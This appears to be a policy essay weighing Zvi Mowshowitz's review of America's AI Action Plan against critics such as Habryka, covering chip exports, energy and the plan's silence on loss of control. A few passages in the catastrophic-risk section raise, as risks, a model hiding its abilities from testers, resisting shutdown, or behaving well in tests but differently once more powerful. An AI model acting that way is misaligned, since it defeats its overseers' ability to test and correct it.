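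Mowshowitz called the proposal "deeply confused". A buyer of American chips can run Chinese models on them, and a customer abroad can use an American model running on chips elsewhere, so he didn't think a country had to buy chips and models together as one stack. If the program just meant selling chips to allies under sensible security rules, he had no objection in principle, and the argument would be about which allies, how many chips and what conditions. He thought companies like Microsoft and Google could market turnkey packages themselves.

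A week later, he made the point more strongly in *The Week in AI Governance*, writing that almost any model can run on almost any advanced chip and that users can "switch on an hour's notice". A reader replied that this was right in direction but heavily overstated. Developers speed up their models with fused kernels, small programs that combine several steps of a calculation and must suit the particular chip. Much of this work relies on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The reader thought an expert team with unlimited money might replace the parts of CUDA that a language model needs within months, but a full replacement would realistically take years.

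The reader's objection somewhat supports the administration's case. If switching is slow and expensive, a country that builds its data centers around Nvidia chips will probably keep buying them, so selling early has lasting value. But the country would be tied only to the chips and their software, and could still run a Chinese model on them. Mowshowitz cared much more about who controls the chips and what they are used for than about who made them.

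He also doubted that China had a rival package to offer. He quoted figures from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while China legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips. With a shortage that large at home, China was unlikely to export many AI chips soon. The administration could reply that it wanted to win customers before the shortage ended.

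Mowshowitz thought the administration contradicted itself most plainly on Nvidia's H20 chip. The plan calls denying foreign adversaries access to advanced computing a matter of national security, yet the administration was preparing to let Nvidia sell H20s directly to China. Kratsios's answer was to keep strict controls on the most advanced chips and license the sale of weaker ones. Kratsios thought the problem with export controls was too few resources for enforcement, not the rules. Mowshowitz replied that if this was so, the government should stop waiving the rules.

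Mowshowitz accepted that some chips are weak enough to sell to China safely, but claimed that "the experts all agree" the H20 is too powerful. That overstates the agreement, although he could point to a letter from 20 national security experts who opposed the sales. His argument about supply is better. Nvidia had reportedly ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, on top of its existing stock, which used scarce factory capacity that could have made chips for American customers.

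He was also alarmed that Kratsios seemed less concerned about smuggling than about Chinese front companies misusing chips they had bought legally. Systems with Nvidia's banned B200 chips cost only about 50 percent more in China, which suggested to Mowshowitz that plenty were getting through, and Reuters had reported a booming trade in repairing banned chips there. Nvidia maintained there was no evidence of diversion. Location checks could help show whether chips were being diverted, but the plan only asks agencies to "explore" them. According to Hashim and colleagues, members of Congress "laid into" Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at several hearings in the first week of December 2026.

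Mowshowitz also objected to the plan's approach to international bodies. The plan would have American diplomats push for AI governance that promotes innovation, reflects American values and counters authoritarian influence, but it does not list safety among these goals. He thought the whole point of international standards, which apply to everyone, was to keep countries from racing each other to the bottom, though he could see why a country in a race would put innovation first at home.

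### Energy, immigration and science funding

Several of his other objections were about policies that the plan does not address. The plan would protect existing power plants, get more out of the current grid and speed up connections for "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn up when needed. It supports new sources such as advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion, but does not mention wind or solar. Mowshowitz thought the country needed every source it could get, including solar with batteries, though there is a reasonable argument for preferring power that is available at any hour. He also thought the proposals focused on connecting existing power and did not include enough about building more. He doubted that new nuclear rules, which were still up to 18 months away, would come soon enough for AI.

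The plan proposes training and apprenticeships to address a shortage of electricians and technicians. Mowshowitz liked apprenticeships but noted that similar training programs had a poor record. He thought the obvious solution was to let in more skilled immigrants, but the administration was moving toward admitting fewer. He also asked how the administration's large cuts to academic science fit with a plan to fund new kinds of AI research and automated laboratories.

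Mowshowitz did not blame the plan's authors for leaving out solar power and visas, because he did not think they had the influence to change Trump's energy or immigration policy. That is a fair way to judge their work, but it makes the plan look better than the policy it belongs to. New data centers will need the same electricity and workers regardless of who was responsible for the omissions.

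## Did the plan neglect catastrophic risk, and was the review too kind to it?

Mowshowitz was troubled most that the plan never mentions AGI, superintelligence, loss of control or human extinction, under those or any other names. Leaving out solar power and visas was a small fault by comparison. Wildeford pointed out that even the statement from Democrats in Congress attacking the plan mentioned AGI once, while the plan did not mention it at all.

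### What the plan names and what it leaves out

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio open *America's AI Action Plan* by promising that winning the race "will" bring a new golden age. Mowshowitz took this to mean that they saw no downside risks worth considering. That is a little unfair even to their introduction, in which they also promise to keep advanced technology from malicious actors and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". That promise takes up only one sentence, after a long passage about new drugs, new materials and unreadable ancient scrolls.

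The three pillars are more specific. The section on testing frontier models, as AGORA reproduces it, covers new national security threats that these models could soon create, from cyberattacks to biological weapons. The section on secure data centers even mentions the possibility that AI could one day have "vastly expanded capabilities". So the plan covers the misuse half of catastrophic risk, at least in outline, but it doesn't indicate how many people an engineered pathogen could kill.

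The plan does not address loss of control, the possibility that people might be unable to stop an AI system. The closest it comes is a section on interpretability and control research, whose stated aim is to make AI dependable enough for military use. An official who followed the plan to the letter would have CAISI check whether an American model can help someone build a weapon, but little in the plan would lead that official to ask whether the model hides its abilities from testers or would resist a shutdown.

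### Why Mowshowitz welcomed it anyway

Mowshowitz explained the silence charitably, believing that the authors were preparing the country for AGI as best they could without saying so. The evidence for this is indirect, because someone worried about AGI would ask for control research, better testing and incident response, but so would a general or a hospital administrator who wanted ordinary AI to work. The views of Dean Ball, the main drafter, don't settle the question either. One commenter on the review described him as a reasonable person who accepts that AI could become dangerous but has mostly argued against concern about extinction.

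Mowshowitz also saw no contradiction in officials calling AI a new industrial revolution while ignoring AGI. If AGI never arrives, AI will still change a great deal, and the plan would suit that world even better.

His verdict depended more on an argument that people who disagree about the danger should do much the same things for now. Part of that argument is his claim that, at current margins, security is capability. He also does not much care if officials irrationally believe there is a 90 percent chance that building minds smarter than humans will work out well, as long as they try to make sure it does, because he thinks the wise precautions at those odds are "remarkably similar to those at 10%". He compares humanity to a startup. Roughly 90 percent of startups fail, but founders who act as though they will fail can't attract investors or employees, so they have to project confidence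 while understanding exactly how startups fail.

People who disagree about the risk of disaster can still agree on precautions that require little sacrifice. If a measure would cut the risk by a tenth, someone who puts the risk at 90 percent would expect nine percentage points of extra safety, and someone who puts it at 10 percent would expect one. Either gain easily justifies testing models before release. But halting frontier training for several years would mean giving up a great deal, and the two could reasonably disagree about whether to do it. Mowshowitz grants that safety and speed will conflict at some point. But a plan built around winning a race gives officials no way to recognize that point and little reason to slow down when they reach it.

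The startup comparison has a similar weakness. Founders can safely give a cheerful pitch because they know what could go wrong. An official who reads the plan gets only the pitch, at least about loss of control. The claim that security is capability also holds only where insecurity shows up in use. A model that behaved well in every test and for every customer would be reliable enough to sell, even if it would behave differently once it had more power.

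### Pleasant surprise on both sides

An accelerationist who posts as Beff Jezos praised Ball by telling him he had dropped his crown, and Anthropic was also encouraged by the plan. Mowshowitz thought both sides could like it partly because people who fear AI had severely lowered their expectations.

Low expectations are easy to find in the coverage. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, described them as "rock bottom". Its writer was braced for a plan that would not even pay lip service to the risks. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told the newsletter that parts of the plan were a "step in the right direction", but that it was a "missed opportunity" to talk openly about loss of control. The writer answered "Of course not" to the question of whether the plan was adequate,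 partly because companies still had no obligation to evaluate their models.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called the plan's emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent". The company wanted more on transparency, including public reporting on safety tests and standards for how developers manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, since it said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, and it stood to gain from faster permits and more government use of AI.

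Harlan Stewart, an AI safety advocate, was more critical. As Mowshowitz paraphrases him, Stewart saw some good ideas but thought the plan failed to take seriously what Sacks himself had called a "potential successor species". He contrasted the plan with the Manhattan Project, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid vaccines. Mowshowitz agreed that most of the precautions lacked urgency and teeth. "Reality does not grade on a curve," he wrote, though he added that people do the best they can under the circumstances. Much of the praise from worried readers was relative to what they had feared.

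### Habryka's case against the plan

Oliver Habryka objected to grading the plan on a curve. In his replies to the review, he called the plan close to the worst piece of policy work he had seen, and he was baffled that so many reasonable people were endorsing it. He agreed that it was competent, but that did not reassure him because he thought its aim was terrible.

Habryka's main argument is that the plan's rhetoric, much of which Mowshowitz had done his best to ignore, is its most important part. The plan has almost no force of its own, and most of its recommendations are vague, so officials will have to decide what they mean. Habryka expected them to take their direction from the overall message. They can easily drop a recommendation that later conflicts with that message or add a new idea that fits it.

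Habryka read the message as a call for full economic mobilization in a race to build the most powerful AI possible, with vast riches for the winner. He thought such a race had a very substantial chance of killing everyone. He would have preferred a plan that explicitly denied any long-term risk from AI, because that would at least be a factual claim, and officials might change course if it proved wrong. He compared his position to that of someone who has spent a career trying to prevent nuclear war, and whose colleagues cheer a government plan to triple the nuclear stockpile because it also mentions iodine to protect people from fallout.

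Habryka also disliked the proposals themselves. He rated all thirty sections and considered about half of them bad. He was harshest on next-generation manufacturing, data center permits, the electric grid and, above all, chip manufacturing. The world's supply of advanced chips passes through a bottleneck, which Habryka considers the best source of leverage for any future agreement to slow AI down. More chip factories in the United States would weaken that leverage. He liked several sections, and thought government use of AI might be the best thing in the plan if it helped officials make better decisions. But he considered most of the good items "nice to haves" that could not make up for the bad ones.

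He concluded that no plan would have been better. He would have liked to see many things, such as diplomacy to prevent a race and the ability to pause near dangerous levels of capability, but he did not insist on any of them. He would have accepted a plan that mostly ignored powerful AI, or one about some side issue in open-source software, because neither would have committed the country to racing.

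Habryka's account of how officials use such documents is plausible. For example, Trump's order on state AI laws, issued less than five months later, left out the plan's protection for "prudent" state laws. But his account also weakens his other argument. If the recommendations have almost no force, the ones he most dislikes do little harm by themselves, and companies had strong commercial reasons to build data centers anyway. His preference for no plan therefore depends mostly on the race language changing what people do. That is possible, but the language was not new, since Trump had already ordered officials in January to pursue dominance in AI.

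The Center for AI Safety shared much of Mowshowitz's objection to describing AI as a race but did not reject the plan. It praised a "surprisingly strong focus on AI safety" but criticized the introduction's claim that the promise of AI is "ours to seize, or to lose" for assuming that Americans must either dominate AI or give up its benefits. People around the world have benefited from electricity and the internet regardless of which country led their development. It thought Washington's real motive was the balance of power with China, and that the government would need to manage that competition as well as speed it up.

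### What Mowshowitz conceded

Mowshowitz at first defended his distinction between the plan's rhetoric and its substance. He agreed that the rhetoric was terrible, though less so than he had expected, and he did not think the proposals came anywhere near full economic mobilization. He could not see how the plan had made an international treaty less likely than it had been a week earlier. He repeated that it was hard to think of a better report that the people in charge would have approved.

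Habryka replied that he could easily think of one. The administration had published many reports with fairly random policy positions, he said, and in other contexts it liked to advertise its skill at negotiating peace. He also objected to Mowshowitz calling the plan good with so few caveats, because readers do not normally take "good" to mean terrible but less destructive than the other plans the same people might have written.

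This seems to have persuaded Mowshowitz, at least about his presentation. After the two talked, he accepted that he should have emphasized more how terrible he found the rhetoric and the administration's overall policy path. He did not edit the review, because by then few people would have seen the change, and planned to address the issue in his weekly post.

Another commenter urged him not to. The commenter argued that countless people were already commenting on Trump's rhetoric, and that Mowshowitz was more useful when he explained what agencies are supposed to do under the plan and who has good ideas for carrying it out. The commenter added that people worried about AI had almost no political capital with this administration, so it was remarkable that they had won any concessions. This is good advice for someone who mainly wants to influence officials, but less so for someone whose readers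 also want to know how much danger they are in.

### His restatement a week later

Mowshowitz ignored the advice. In a heading in *The Week in AI Governance*, he praised the plan's "Good Marginal Proposals" and condemned its "Terrible Rhetoric". He still thought the proposals were as good as anyone could reasonably have hoped for, given that people like Sacks could veto them.

But Mowshowitz now accepted that a document without legal force might have much of its effect through its rhetoric, a view close to Habryka's. He also worried that officials might take praise for the proposals as an endorsement of the whole approach, or as agreement that the plan was sufficient and that they need not talk about the dangers it left out. He had not been focusing on this when he wrote the review. He blamed the plan's silence on those dangers for leaving officials with little to talk about except winning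 a race, which Sacks measured by market share.

He also answered Habryka's point about treaties differently. He wrote that none of the proposals made international cooperation harder, but that the rhetoric was "a completely different story" because it pushed China to race as well. He also discussed a working paper from the think tank RAND on how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with limits on advanced AI. The researchers found that strong verification was possible but needed more research on hardware and machine learning. Mowshowitz wanted that work to start whether or not anyone ended up making a deal, but an administration that talks only about winning has less reason to fund it.

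Mowshowitz also qualified his argument about odds, saying he was happy to let officials be optimistic in public if they took the necessary precautions. "But if you dismiss the important dangers entirely, then your chances get much worse," he added.

Remarks by Kratsios showed how this could happen. In Wildeford's summary, Kratsios called the Biden administration's policy "fear-driven" and obsessed with hypothetical risks. Mowshowitz read the plan as a case of officials using such language to insult their predecessors while still taking sensible precautions. But he thought they would drift by default toward treating every precaution as a product of fear, and that avoiding this would take deliberate effort.

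### Did the rhetoric steer policy?

Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the plan's emphasis on national security seemed prescient by its first anniversary because AI's cyber and autonomous capabilities had advanced so much. But they also reported that the White House had departed from the plan in how it dealt with security vulnerabilities, for instance by telling Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 model. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) accused the administration of undermining its own strategy of spreading American AI around the world. The embargo is some evidence against Habryka's theory, since exporting American AI was one of the plan's most prominent themes. It is not much evidence of concern about loss of control, because keeping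 a powerful model away from foreigners also makes sense in a race.

On 14 September 2026, Trump was still calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later, he met AI executives at the White House, and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

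The controls include protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These seem closer to the problem of loss of control than the plan's tests for hacking and weapons skills. Trump had just dismissed the danger, yet he was asking companies to address it and planning a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. This supports Mowshowitz's habit of judging governments by their actions. But the accord was voluntary, and Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers on the same day. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which sounds a lot like the Action Plan's introduction.

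Around the same time, Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The administration's plan had never used the term, but agencies were now supposed to use it for all AI, presumably including chatbots that answer routine questions. Neither omitting the term nor applying it to everything helps officials distinguish today's systems from ones that nobody could control.

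The plan's language doesn't deserve all the credit or blame for this, because Trump's views influenced both the plan and the later decisions. The plan and the decisions would probably resemble each other even if no official had reread the introduction.

In October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which had formally adopted its charter by mid-month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its chairs met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is still nonbinding, so a company that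 misses a deadline breaks no law.
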